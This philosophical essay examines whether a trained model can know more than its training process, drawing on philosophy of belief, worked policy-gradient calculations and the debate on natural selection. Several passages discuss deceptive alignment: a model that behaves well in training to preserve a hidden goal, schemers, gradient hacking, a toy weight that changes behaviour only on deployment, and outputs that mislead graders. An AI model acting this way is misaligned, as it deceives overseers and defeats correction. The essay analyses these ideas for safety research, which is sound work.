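# What it means for a trained model to understand more than the process that trained it

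## The parts of a training run and which of them could hold beliefs

In machine learning, programmers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They pick a neural network with a very large number of adjustable numbers (its weights) and a measure of how well the network does, then run a procedure that changes the weights to improve that measure. The resulting network is the model. The training run is the whole computation that produced it, including the data and whatever scored the model along the way.

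People who write about AI safety often say that a model may come to know more than the process that trained it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, gave an argument of this kind in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose designers reward a model for reaching the end of a maze, but the model has learned the goal of reaching a green arrow that always stood there. If the model works out that it is in training, and what training selects for, it has a reason to head for the end of the maze for now, so that training leaves its goal unchanged, and to pursue green arrows once it is deployed. This can be described as the model knowing more than the process meant to correct it, so that training will fail to shape it. Comparing what the two know can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that training cannot fail, because gradient descent adjusts every weight in the model and so nothing in the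 model can be hidden from it.

A training run has many parts, and most of them are poor candidates for knowing anything. But both arguments treat the training process as something that knows some things and not others.

### One training run

Suppose a company wants a model that writes correct Python functions. One training task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The task comes with three unit tests, each a few lines of code that call the function on a fixed input and compare the output with a fixed answer. The tests check that [5] gives 5, [3, 1, 2] gives 2, and [4, 9, 1, 7, 6] gives 6.

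The designers are the people who set this up, and their intent is to give customers functions that work. The specification is what they wrote down, which is the task text and the rule that an answer counts as correct if it passes the three tests. It already falls short of the intent. All three test lists have an odd length, so a function that always returns the middle item of the sorted list will pass, even though the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle items. A function that just looks up the three answers in a table will also pass.

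The grader is the program that runs the tests. In other training runs, the grader is a person or a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. The grader's output is the reward signal, which is 1 if the function passes all three tests and 0 if not. The data are the task texts and the answers the model writes. The update rule, nearly always some form of gradient descent, estimates for each weight whether a small change would raise or lower the score, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises it.

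In one step of training, the model might write sixteen answers to the median task, five of which pass. The update rule then changes the weights so that answers like those five become more likely and answers like the other eleven become less likely. The run moves to another task and repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Over the run, these updates change the model's policy, the rule that takes it from a situation (a task text) to an action (some code).

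### Prediction loss and reward

Most language models go through an earlier stage in which nobody runs any tests. The model reads existing text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The usual loss, a score where lower is better, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. If a line of code in the data continues with "count" and the model gave "count" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the model had given it 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The update rule pushes the average loss down.

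Reinforcement learning, the stage with the unit tests, has no such answer key. The model writes a whole function and receives a single number as its reward. The update rule pushes up the expected return, which is the average total reward over the answers the model tends to write. The training data therefore change as the model changes, unlike when it predicts a fixed body of text.

The standard for a good output also differs between the two stages. When the model learns to predict text, that text includes the mistakes of the people who wrote it, so where a careless programmer is about to write a bug, the best prediction is the bug. A model with a low loss needs to tell careful programmers from careless ones, because it has to predict both. When the model is trained on a reward, only the grader's score counts, so the model can get a 1 with code that no person has ever written, or with the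 lookup table.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Safety researchers have terms for the case where training produces a model that itself searches for good answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and a planning program is one too. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because although it keeps the water in, the searching happened when a person designed it.

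In this vocabulary, the learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and the standard it uses is the base objective. If the model it produces also runs a search, that model is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined from Greek as the opposite of "meta"). A coding model that internally drafted several functions and kept whichever would run fastest would be a learned optimizer with speed as its own objective, regardless of what the company had asked for. Programmers specify the base objective but not the learned one, which is whatever did well enough in training. The base objective can therefore differ from what the designers want (the outer alignment problem), and the learned objective can differ from the base objective (the inner alignment problem).

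It is uncertain how often ordinary training produces such models. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a reply to the claim that it will, argues that search uses too much computation and memory for gradient descent to select for it.

However, an optimizer in this sense need not know anything. Hubinger and colleagues write that they generally think of the base optimizer as a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent, and they hoped to replace the older term "optimization daemons" because it sounded anthropomorphic. Such language is hard to avoid, though. In *Mesa-Optimization*, a short reference entry, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom allow that gradient descent may in some sense be "trying" to do what its developers want. A reader who ignores the scare quotes is treating a search procedure as an agent with an aim, and can then easily start attributing opinions to it.

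### What a belief requires

A belief is the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers disagree about what sort of state this is, but they agree more about what it does. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), most hold that beliefs typically arise from evidence and typically lead their holder to act in ways that would satisfy the holder's desires if the beliefs were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that believing something false is a mistake, whereas wanting something that isn't the case is not. These accounts give four conditions for a belief, which are that it represents the world as being some way, can be false, responds to evidence, and guides action.

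Take a designer at the company who thinks that her tests cover lists of even length. She is wrong. She would change her mind on opening the test file, and until she does she will go on telling her colleagues that the model is ready to release. All four conditions are there. (Delusions seem to resist evidence, and some philosophers conclude that a belief need not respond to it, but this hardly matters for a case as ordinary as hers.)

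The accounts disagree about what has to lie behind such behaviour. Representationalists require an internal state that stands for the supposed fact and plays the right causal role. Dispositionalists look at the pattern of actual and possible behaviour, and treat the internal machinery as incidental. Even representationalists can have fairly demanding requirements for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria with internal magnets, which in the northern hemisphere guide them down and away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The magnet's function is to indicate where the safe water is, so in a thin sense it represents something. Dretske still denies that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thinks belief requires many such systems working together, partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

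One objection to comparing a model with its training at all draws on what Gilbert Ryle called a category-mistake in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university for another institution of the same kind, when it is the way those he has seen are organised. Similarly, Ryle notes, a shopper who buys a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove can't say she bought a pair of gloves as well. A model stands to its training run roughly as a glove stands to the pair. Each answer the model writes in training is a step of the run, so whatever the model computes there, the run computes too, and the run is not a separate thing that could know less. I would not rely too heavily on the label, since one can weigh a glove against a pair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category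 Mistakes* reports that philosophers have no agreed definition of the term and still dispute whether such sentences are meaningless or merely false. But it is useful to ask anyone making the comparison which part of the run they mean and what that part is supposed to know.

Daniel Dennett's test for belief is more generous. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers designed it to, which is how people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity.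 Chess computers therefore count as believers, but a lectern does not. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we did not already know. A thermostat is the simplest case he is willing to discuss, and he thinks its beliefs would become richer only as it gained more ways to sense the room and control the temperature.

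### Sorting the parts

Designers and human graders can hold beliefs on any account that allows for beliefs at all. Their intent is a state they are in, not a separate thing that could hold beliefs. The specification and the data are text and code. They may express what people believed when they wrote them, but a gap in the specification is an oversight by the people who wrote it.

Unit tests don't meet the criteria for holding beliefs. The strongest argument that they do relies on Dretske's magnet, because the designers gave each test the job of indicating correct code, and a test that passes the middle-item function has done that job badly. But a test does not learn, and it would return the same verdict however much evidence there was against it. Unit tests also fail Dennett's criterion, since anyone who can read three lines of Python can predict their output without mentioning beliefs.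 The case for the reward number is even weaker, because it is just a 1 or a 0 in a log file.

The trained model may be able to hold beliefs. When shown the error message from a failed test, it will often rewrite the faulty line, which looks like a response to evidence that guides action. A dispositionalist could count this as belief if the pattern is broad enough, but a representationalist would want to know what is inside the model. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that the classic literature credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs only on a strongly dispositionalist view, or in a borrowed sense. They add that large language models challenge this restriction, since they might represent enough to count as having beliefs on a wider range of theories. Behaviour in training alone will not settle whether a model has beliefs, and a similar problem arises for optimizers. Hubinger told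 AXRP that he and his co-authors defined optimizers by their internal mechanism, and not by anything like Dennett's stance, because a model with an internal objective and a model with a collection of heuristics can behave identically in training and differently afterwards.

The remaining part is the update rule, and opinion on it is divided. It responds to data, and what it does depends on the results, so someone with a low enough bar for belief may say that it has beliefs. The likely objection resembles one made about evolution. Dennett held that natural selection can only be fully understood from the intentional stance. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that the supposed beliefs of "Mother Nature" add nothing to the explanation, because she simply does what she "desires". One could say much the same of gradient descent, since it is hard to see what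 a belief would add once we know that it moves the weights towards a lower loss.

### What the model could know more than

With the parts laid out, the claim that a model knows more than its training splits into several claims, each with its own test.

A model can tell apart outputs that receive the same reward. The three unit tests give both the correct median function and the middle-item function a 1, but a model may well compute the difference between the two. A signal's resolution is how finely it separates policies, and one can measure it without assuming the signal has beliefs. If training goes wrong here, it is because two different policies earned the same score, which can happen without the model deceiving anyone.

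If a programmer who reads the code replaces the tests, the word "knows" becomes literal. She is an evaluator, meaning a grader that can hold beliefs and be mistaken. She may approve a function because she believes it handles every list, while the model represents the case in which it breaks. Paul Christiano uses the term "epistemic dominance" for one set of beliefs being better informed than another, from a given observer's standpoint. The term applies only when both sides have beliefs.

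A model can also have information about the designers' intent that their specification lacks. A model that has read many statistics textbooks can represent the rule for even-length lists, which the company's tests left out, and perhaps also that the company would have wanted it included. It doesn't follow that the model knows more than the designers, who learned the rule at school and forgot to test for it.

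One can also compare gradient descent and a trained model as learning procedures. Gradient descent learns by changing weights over many steps, while a trained model can sometimes learn a pattern from a few examples in its prompt with its weights fixed. One could give both the same twenty examples and count the errors each makes on new ones. The result would be valid whether or not either has beliefs.

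## What a single gradient step has access to

The update rule is the part of a training run that people most often credit with knowing what the task is, and its calculation is simple enough to do by hand. We can reduce the coding model from the median task to one decision, whether to sort the list before returning the middle item. A single adjustable number z, the logit, sets the probability p that the model sorts, through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0, p is 0.5, so the model sorts half the time.

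Suppose it sorts, so the function passes all three tests and the grader returns a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of update rule for reinforcement learning on language models, then computes how steeply the logarithm of p rises with z, which for this formula is 1 − p, or 0.5. The rule multiplies that by the reward and by a learning rate, a small constant that the programmers choose to keep the steps short. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which moves z from 0 to 0.05 and p from 0.5 to about 0.5125.

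If the model had left the list unsorted, it would have failed the tests (the middle item of [3, 1, 2] is 1), the reward would have been 0, and z would not have changed. Programmers usually subtract the average reward first, so that failures also have an effect. In the earlier batch of sixteen answers with five passes, the average is 0.3125, so each pass counts as 0.6875 and each failure as −0.3125.

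One step is a noisy estimate of the slope of the expected return. In this example, the expected return equals p, because sorting earns 1 and not sorting earns 0. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at z = 0. Before scaling by the learning rate, each step is either 0.5 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is also 0.25. Over many steps, the rule therefore tends to increase the expected return, although no single step contains the expected return itself.

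The calculation used a reward, a derivative and a constant. It didn't include the list, the median, or the reason sorting helped. Every number would have been the same if the two actions had been turning left and turning right in a maze, and turning left had led to the exit. A real model has billions of weights instead of just z, and backpropagation computes the derivative for each one, but the update rule still uses only rewards, derivatives and constants.

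### The argument that there is nothing to exceed

Someone who thinks it is a category error to compare a model's understanding with gradient descent's can now set the argument out in steps.

1. A model can understand a task better than the update rule does only if the update rule has some understanding of the task.
2. Understanding a task requires, at the least, representing it as being some way, and such a representation could be false.
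3. The update rule keeps no representation of the task. It has rewards, derivatives and a learning rate.
4. So the rule has no understanding of the task, good or bad, for the model to exceed.

The second premise repeats one of the ordinary criteria for belief, and few people would dispute it. The first is open to a pedantic objection, because a geologist knows more geology than a pebble does even though the pebble knows none. In this sense, "the model understands more than gradient descent" is true, but it becomes true as soon as the model understands anything, so it applies to even the weakest models. People who make the comparison generally want it to mark the point at which training can no longer correct a model, and a claim that was already true near the start of training can't do that.

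The third premise needs more care. Many training runs use an update rule called Adam, which stores running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, so it has a kind of memory. The rule's estimates can also be wrong. If a glitch in the test program passes an unsorted function, the step lowers z, which is the wrong direction if the aim is to raise the expected return. It would not be absurd to call this a misrepresentation, but it misrepresents the slope of the score with respect to z. The stored averages also describe slopes, and neither they nor the estimate describes medians. The premise therefore holds if "the task" means finding medians. If "the task" only means raising the score, a determined opponent could say that the rule represents a small local piece of it.

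### What reward does to a model

The word "reward" is probably part of why people treat the update rule as if it had an opinion, since it suggests a trainer who is pleased with what the model did and tells it so. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), proposes replacing the word with "cognition-updater" to see how much of that impression remains. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens habits such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the robot's view. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner asks why it would then want to seize the button, since its training strengthened habits for handling trash and never strengthened any thought about the button.

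Turner argues that reward serves to change the network, or as he puts it, to chisel cognition into it, and not to measure how good an outcome is. The step worked above supports this, because the effect of a reward of 1 depends on the model's current state. At p = 0.5 it moved z by 0.05, and at p = 0.99 it would move z by only 0.001. Turner also predicts that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above everything else. That does not follow from the arithmetic, because the update would strengthen thoughts about reward as readily as thoughts about trash if they led to rewarded actions. Turner accepts that this can happen but expects such motives to be secondary, and he limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of their environment.

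Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Suppose the small model's weights strongly favor not sorting, but it sorts anyway because of the random draw. The update then weakens those weights, even though they contributed most to the computation before the reward. The rule raises the probability of the action the model took, whatever the model computed beforehand.

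Sam Ringer makes a similar point in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022), which he wrote after noticing that he had misunderstood how programmers implement reinforcement learning. He had pictured a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. In the usual implementation, as in the coding run, the score goes to the update rule, and the model never receives it. Ringer imagines that a conscious model would wake with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious, and then wake again with slightly different inclinations. In his revised analogy, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do, and kills the rest, without giving any of them a biscuit.

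A comment on Ringer's post points out that the breeding analogy also has a fault. Gradient descent changes one model by small steps, so the result depends on where the steps began. It does not pick a finished model with a low loss out of all the possible ones. A model could also see its reward if a programmer printed the score in the next prompt. Ringer concludes that a model's learned goal obviously won't be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see any. This goes too far, since people can want things they have never been given, and a model that has read about training could presumably represent a score that nobody shows it. Still, his description of the loop is right for the common case, and it removes one reason for thinking that training informs the model of its goal.

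### Acting on every weight

The best case for crediting gradient descent with something like knowledge is that it can change every part of a model. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) that AI systems are "white boxes", because their developers can read and change everything inside them. In a sentence that drew particular attention from critics, they wrote that if a model is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less ..." in future, since training can dismantle the circuitry the plan needs and rebuild it into something that improves performance. Gradient descent adjusts the parts that do the planning, whereas a human supervisor sees only what an employee says and does.

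*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, examines whether part of a network could steer its own updates to preserve a goal that training would otherwise remove. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so a subnetwork can't shield any part of itself as long as its outputs affect the loss through a chain of differentiable steps. If it pushes the rest of the network towards bad answers, gradient descent simultaneously breaks up the subnetwork, scrambles its inputs, weakens its outgoing connections, and makes the rest of the network less responsive to it.

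Conjecture also considers whether a subnetwork could blackmail gradient descent with a tripwire that makes the loss explode if the subnetwork changes much. A cautious engineer who knew about the tripwire might leave the subnetwork alone. Gradient descent computes only the slope at the current weights, so it sets off the tripwire and then trains away the damage. Plain gradient descent also keeps no record of past steps, so a subnetwork can't get it to accept a higher loss now in return for a lower one later. These are good reasons to think that gradient descent is hard to manipulate, but they hold because the rule has too little information to represent the threat or the deal.

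Conjecture limits the argument to training on data that the model's outputs cannot influence, which excludes reinforcement learning. In the median task, the derivatives run back through the model's probabilities but not through the unit tests, which enter only as a finished score. The update rule therefore has no information about how a different function would have changed the result.

#### A weight with no effect in training

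Adding a second weight to the small model shows what it means for a gradient step to act on every weight. Now z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 1 only when the prompt shows that the model is working for a customer. During training x₂ is always 0. Suppose w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at −10. In training, z is at first 0 and p is 0.5, as before. If the model sorts and earns a reward of 1, the derivative is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for w₁ and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for w₂, so the step changes w₁ to 0.05 and leaves w₂ at −10. After many more steps w₁ might reach 4. The model then sorts about 98% of the time in training, but for customers z is 4 − 10 = −6, and it sorts about once in every 400 tasks.

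The rule had complete access to w₂ and correctly computed its local effect as zero each time. Anyone reading the weights could also have seen the −10, but they would have needed to know what x₂ responds to in order to interpret it. The word "notice" conflates having access to a weight with understanding it. The rule has each weight's local effect on the score, but no information about what the weight means or what it would do in a situation that training never includes.

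Belrose and Pope could fairly answer that a murder plot takes more than one idle weight, because planning it uses part of the network that training could put to better use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a more careful argument of this kind. It compares a model that simply tries to do well by whatever standard training applies with a schemer, which tries to do well only because this serves some long-term goal. The schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether doing well is still its best strategy. Redwood Research suggests that one might expect this reasoning to atrophy to the extent that it goes unused in training, leaving the simpler model.

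That could happen, and some common training techniques would make it more likely. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks every weight a little at each step, so it would gradually move the −10 toward zero. But it acts on weights whether or not what they encode is dangerous, so it would also shrink a weight that made the model call for help in an emergency, if no emergency came up in training.

A plan may also be active throughout training and raise the score. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, one of the replies to Belrose and Pope, describes a model whose goal has nothing to do with people, but which understands that it has to score well for now. Gradient descent would make this model better at scoring but, according to the reply, would not push it towards a different goal, because many goals lead to the same good behaviour in training. This assumes that a network can keep a goal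 apart from the skills that serve it, and real models may not separate them so neatly. Still, the reply shows that Belrose and Pope need a further premise, because gradient descent acts against a plan only where some small change away from the plan would improve the score.

#### What the replies dispute

Pope later complained that critics had misread the white-box argument. One of them had objected that having a network's weights is a long way from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that the argument was about control and had almost nothing to do with understanding the network. Pope's point was that an optimizer can shape a system much more precisely when it works directly on the system's insides, even if the person running the optimizer doesn't know how the system works. This clarification gives up any suggestion that training involves knowledge of the plan. The remaining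 claim is about the effects of a procedure, and the small model is a partial counterexample to it.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) wanted everyone to drop the terms "black box" and "white box" and agree on two facts. The first is that developers can look at every weight and activation in a language model and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do with a brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might still take decades to satisfactorily explain why it didn't answer "banana". Both can be true because training a weight doesn't require anyone or anything to explain it.

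Byrnes also offers a counterexample from ordinary life. A person can have a secret desire for years and never act on it, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. Belrose, replying under the post, asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes could know that it wasn't doing so. I — 

like Byrnes himself, to judge by his own guess — would put the difference down to how brains learn. He suspects that the brain edits desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, which revises estimates of value from one moment to the next, and which he considers much cruder than gradient descent. His example then limits the white-box argument to systems trained like current language models, for which he finds many of the essay's optimistic points plausible. Belrose rejects that limit, and thinks the argument holds wherever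 developers align a system by optimizing its insides directly.

Sam Marks, another safety researcher, accepted more of the white-box case in a comment on Byrnes's post. He agreed that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to hold on to thinking that doesn't help it earn reward. But he worried that if people score the outputs, training favours whatever looks good to them, which may include subtle errors that mislead them into giving a higher score. Precise control over every weight doesn't prevent this, because training adjusts the weights to produce more of what the graders wrongly approved.

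### Beliefs for an addition algorithm

The category-error argument relied on a fairly strict standard for representing a task. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano deliberately adopts a much looser one and considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. We can ask it questions and treat its answers as its beliefs. We can also take something like Dennett's intentional stance towards it, as when we say a chess program is trying to win, or look at how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in this last sense it knows that 113327 is prime.

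When a commenter asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter. One could say that it has such beliefs, or that it has beliefs about which operations will please God. He can allow both readings because he wants a question-answering system that is better informed than any simpler computation, however one reads beliefs into the computation, and such a system can easily match fixed beliefs that the computation does nothing to make accurate. His main restriction is that one must not do the hard work in ascribing the beliefs. A codebook that translated z = 0.05 into a correct definition of the median would break this rule, since the definition would come from the codebook.

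On this standard gradient descent can have beliefs, so the category-error argument fails if it claims that the rule couldn't have any. The argument is stronger as a claim about which beliefs the rule has. If we treat the rule as trying to raise the score, the step from 0 to 0.05 suggests a belief that sorting is worth doing more often. Testing whether the step depends on the facts supports attributing less to the rule. If statisticians had defined the median differently and the company had left its three tests alone, the step would have been the same. It would have changed only if the reward had changed, so whatever the rule "knows" about medians comes from individual test scores.

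### The rule alone or the whole run

Christiano's looser standard also applies to larger computations. He describes one that starts with labelled images, searches for a simple program that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. We can ascribe beliefs about the new image to this whole computation, for instance that the image contains a curve typical of pictures of dogs. That belief comes from the program the search found, and the search procedure alone does not have it.

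Whether a model can contain more knowledge than its training depends on what "training" means. If it means only the update rule, then a model that has learned anything about Python contains more knowledge of Python than the rule does. If it means the whole run, the model is part of the run, so it can't contain more knowledge than the run does. The run may contain more, because earlier versions of the model may have contained knowledge that the final version has lost.

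This second answer assumes that a whole has the beliefs of its parts, which people don't always accept. For example, a company with one French-speaking employee does not obviously know French. The answer also depends on when the training run ends, because a released model that reads a newspaper published after training can learn things that no part of the run contained.

Both arguments about the model in the maze shift between these meanings. The claim that a model can outwit its training is plausible because the update rule contains no representation of what the model is planning, but "outwit" implies an opponent who misjudged the plan. The claim that nothing can hide from training is plausible because the plan is somewhere in the run, in weights that the rule adjusts. But the rule uses only information about how small changes to those weights would affect the score, so it will not necessarily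 act against the plan.

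## Natural selection and the human mind

People who say that a model can outgrow its training usually use human evolution as their example. The blog post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the standard version. Natural selection gave people a sex drive, which reliably led to children before contraception. People later worked out how reproduction happens, and then how selection happens, and many now have sex on the pill. The writer knows where the sex drive comes from, but knowing this does not turn it into a wish to reproduce. The writer does want children, but not enough to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, which someone set on spreading their genes would do.

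The discovery of natural selection explains little of the gap between what people pursue and what leaves descendants. People used condoms long before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and a couple needs to know only how conception happens. The gap can also arise without any intelligence or understanding. The same post describes a hypothetical insect that tries to mate with anything that has a red dot on it, including the Japanese flag.

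So it is unclear what people exceeded. The post calls evolution "something stupid" that doesn't know in any meaningful sense that it has an objective. But its account depends on selection having favoured sex as a means to children, and it is not easy to explain how a process without a mind could favour one thing as a means to another.

### Selecting for one of two traits

Frogs that snap at flies and eat them leave more offspring than frogs that don't, so selection has preserved the habit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism* (2008), asks what selection preserved it for. If every small black dot near the pond is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots snap at the same things and eat the same meals. The difference in aim would matter only in a pond where most of the dots were something else, such as BB pellets.

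The difficulty lies in the word "for". Picking the frogs that catch flies also picks the frogs that catch black dots, since they are the same frogs. But picking frogs *for* catching flies is not the same as picking them for catching dots. Philosophers call phrases like "picking for" intensional, meaning that swapping two descriptions of the same thing can make a true sentence false. "Believes" is a familiar example, because someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star.

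Fodor can think of only two things that could settle which trait was selected for, and one is an intention. His example is Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she selects for price because that is what she has in mind. If zinnias with no roots sold better, she would breed those. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can't settle the matter this way.

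The other candidate is a law of nature, since a law covers cases that never occurred as well as those that did. If it were a law that big animals outcompete small ones, we could work out what would have happened in a pond nobody has seen. Fodor doubts that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the animal and on its surroundings. Matching the colour of the background hides an animal from predators, but may also hide it from mates. He concludes that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have.

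Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini devoted half of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) to this argument, and most reviewers were hostile. In an update for the paperback, they complained that critics had misread them. They accept common descent. They also accept that when two traits always occur together, one may cause reproductive success while the other has no effect, and that scientists can find out which. They claim that selection itself can't distinguish them. A scientist can suppress one trait and watch what happens, or take the animal apart, whereas selection responds only to the correlation between traits and offspring, which is the same for traits that always occur together.

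### Causes in place of intentions

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers with an example from the book itself. Suppose that some animals in a population have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise, and that some generations later every animal has one. Both traits have spread, so there was selection *of* both. But the animals survived because of the pumping, so there was selection *for* pumping only. Sober's definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully.

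A children's toy illustrates the same point. It holds big red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. It also contains discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top. The toy sorts the balls by colour as reliably as by size, but only their size determines whether they fall. The three unit tests in the median task select in the same way.

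Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply to the book in 2010. They argued that a moth's dark wing colour helps it survive, and that this causal role distinguishes the colour from whatever else happens to accompany it, without any further mechanism. Sober adds that no mechanism could come between a trait's causing reproductive success and its being selected for, because these are the same fact.

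Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that if selection for a trait is by definition what the trait did for earlier animals, selection can't explain anything, just as John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being an unmarried man. But biologists use what hearts did for earlier animals to explain why later animals have hearts, so the explanation isn't empty.

Their point about correlation is harder to dismiss, because selection affects two traits alike as long as they never separate. But a mutation that muffled the heart's thump and left its pumping intact would not harm its carriers, whereas one that stopped the pumping would kill them. Biologists can produce such cases by disabling one gene, then another, then both. As Sober says, these experiments reveal causes that were already at work. A trait can therefore cause an animal's success even if nothing has distinguished it from the traits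 that accompany it.

This reply does not help much with the frogs. The heart's pumping and thumping have different effects, but a frog that aims at flies and one that aims at black dots would make the same snaps, eat the same meals and produce the same number of tadpoles. Fodor separates this problem from his general one. Mental states differ in their content, and data about reproductive success can't distinguish two states with the same results. A physiologist might settle the question by examining what the frog's visual system responds to, but that evidence would come from the frog, not the history of selection.

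Before contraception, a desire for sex and a desire for descendants would have led to much the same behaviour much of the time. The pill separated the two by letting people have sex without conceiving.

Researchers have since trained agents in the same situation, where two goals earn the same reward. Fodor himself drew the parallel with learning, remarking that what selection selects for is a lot like what reinforcement reinforces. Stevan Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, thinks Fodor drew the wrong conclusions from this parallel, perhaps by stretching Chomsky's argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone. That may explain why Fodor was so sceptical of both evolution and learning, but the narrower point about aims with identical results holds even if Harnad is right.

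However, the two wishes were not equally available to selection, which works only on traits that occur. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* points out that the real objective would have been something like increasing the relative frequency of one's alleles (variants of genes), and that no reptile or australopithecine could represent an allele. This is partly why people have a sex drive rather than a wish to spread their alleles, and it would be odd to call that a mistake.

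### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett makes the best case for continuing to talk as if selection had reasons. Some birds lure predators away from the nest with a display that makes the bird look like easy prey. Suppose the display is a reflex and the bird has no idea what it is for. Dennett holds that deceiving predators is still the reason for the display and is why it evolved. In his view, neither the bird, its ancestors nor anyone else appreciated that reason.

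*Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett agrees that the theory implies this, and thinks Turing showed the same about computing, where a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

Dennett also made the stronger claim, quoted in Nanay (2006), that our thoughts are about things only in a derived way, as a product of "Mother Nature", just as a robot's states are about things because of the people who built it. This is less convincing, because the robot's builders have thoughts of their own to pass on and natural selection does not. Fodor would call it circular to explain what thoughts are about by what selection was for. Sober's definition avoids this circularity, but then the reason for the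 bird's display is just the effect that caused it to spread. Von Bülow takes a similar position. He agrees with Dennett that we cannot see the real patterns in selection through physics alone, but credits selection with "design" only in the minimal sense that it fulfils its function.

We can test whether the mental language adds anything by taking a case where it sounds natural. Suppose a population of 75 males and 25 females produces 300 young. Each has one mother and one father, so the average female has 12 offspring and the average male has 4. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, a parent who produces only daughters can expect three times as many grandchildren as one who produces only sons. This arithmetic gives the whole prediction, and it would give the opposite one if females were in the majority, so saying that nature has noticed a shortage of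 females and is correcting it adds nothing. Sober uses this model, which comes from the geneticist R. A. Fisher, to answer Fodor's doubts about laws. The model is general, covers populations that never existed, and specifies the conditions under which there will be selection for producing daughters.

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways biologists sometimes attribute agency. They may treat an organism as an agent that pursues survival and reproduction, or treat selection itself as an agent that chooses among traits. Okasha thinks the first can be justified where an organism's parts and behaviour work together towards a single end, and is much more critical of the second.

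The sex ratio shows why. Treating a mother as if she wanted grandchildren gives the right answer, but treating selection as if it wanted a thriving population often doesn't. A population with more females than males could grow faster, but selection pushes the ratio back towards equal numbers. Sober notes more generally that selection replaces less fit traits with fitter ones without necessarily raising the average number of offspring. Selection therefore doesn't behave much like an agent trying to raise that average.

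### How much selection can store

One can compare natural selection with a person, without assuming that either has beliefs, by setting the amount of information that selection can add to a genome in each generation against how fast the person learns.

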